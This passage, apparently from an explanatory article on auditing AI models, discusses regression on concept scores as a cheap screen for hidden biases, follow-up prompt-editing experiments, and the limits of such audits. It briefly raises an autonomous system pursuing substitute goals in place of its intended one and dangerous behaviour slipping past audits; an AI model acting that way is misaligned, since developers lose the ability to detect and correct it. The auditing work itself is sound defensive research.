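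### Which decisions can a cheap screen support?

Those numbers would be quite good for a screen, though poor for a final verdict. The regression has reduced 100 candidates to about 14, with almost no extra computation once the concept scores exist. Karvonen and colleagues spent about $1 to $2 on each complete investigation, with 5 to 15 experiments on edited prompts. At that price, following up all 14 would cost less than $30. Experiments on long answers may need more careful editing and cost more, but a false alarm at this stage still does much less harm than a bias that reaches users. It therefore makes sense to set a low threshold for flagging a concept, and to flag concepts with a large simple correlation as well as those with a large weight, since weak training can amplify both.

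A regression can also help a developer compare two versions of a network. If the inputs and concept scores are identical, any difference in the regression weights must come from a difference in the networks' outputs. The developer can then look for the cause, which might be a concept the regression omitted.

A developer shouldn't use the size of a weight to decide how large a correction to make, as the length penalty showed. A weight near zero isn't a good reason to skip a test for a dangerous behaviour either, because the behaviour might be absent from the audit data or the effects of two concepts might cancel out. Before releasing a system that acts on its own, a developer needs evidence about what it does when the intended goal and its likely substitutes conflict. A regression on data where they always coincide doesn't provide that evidence.
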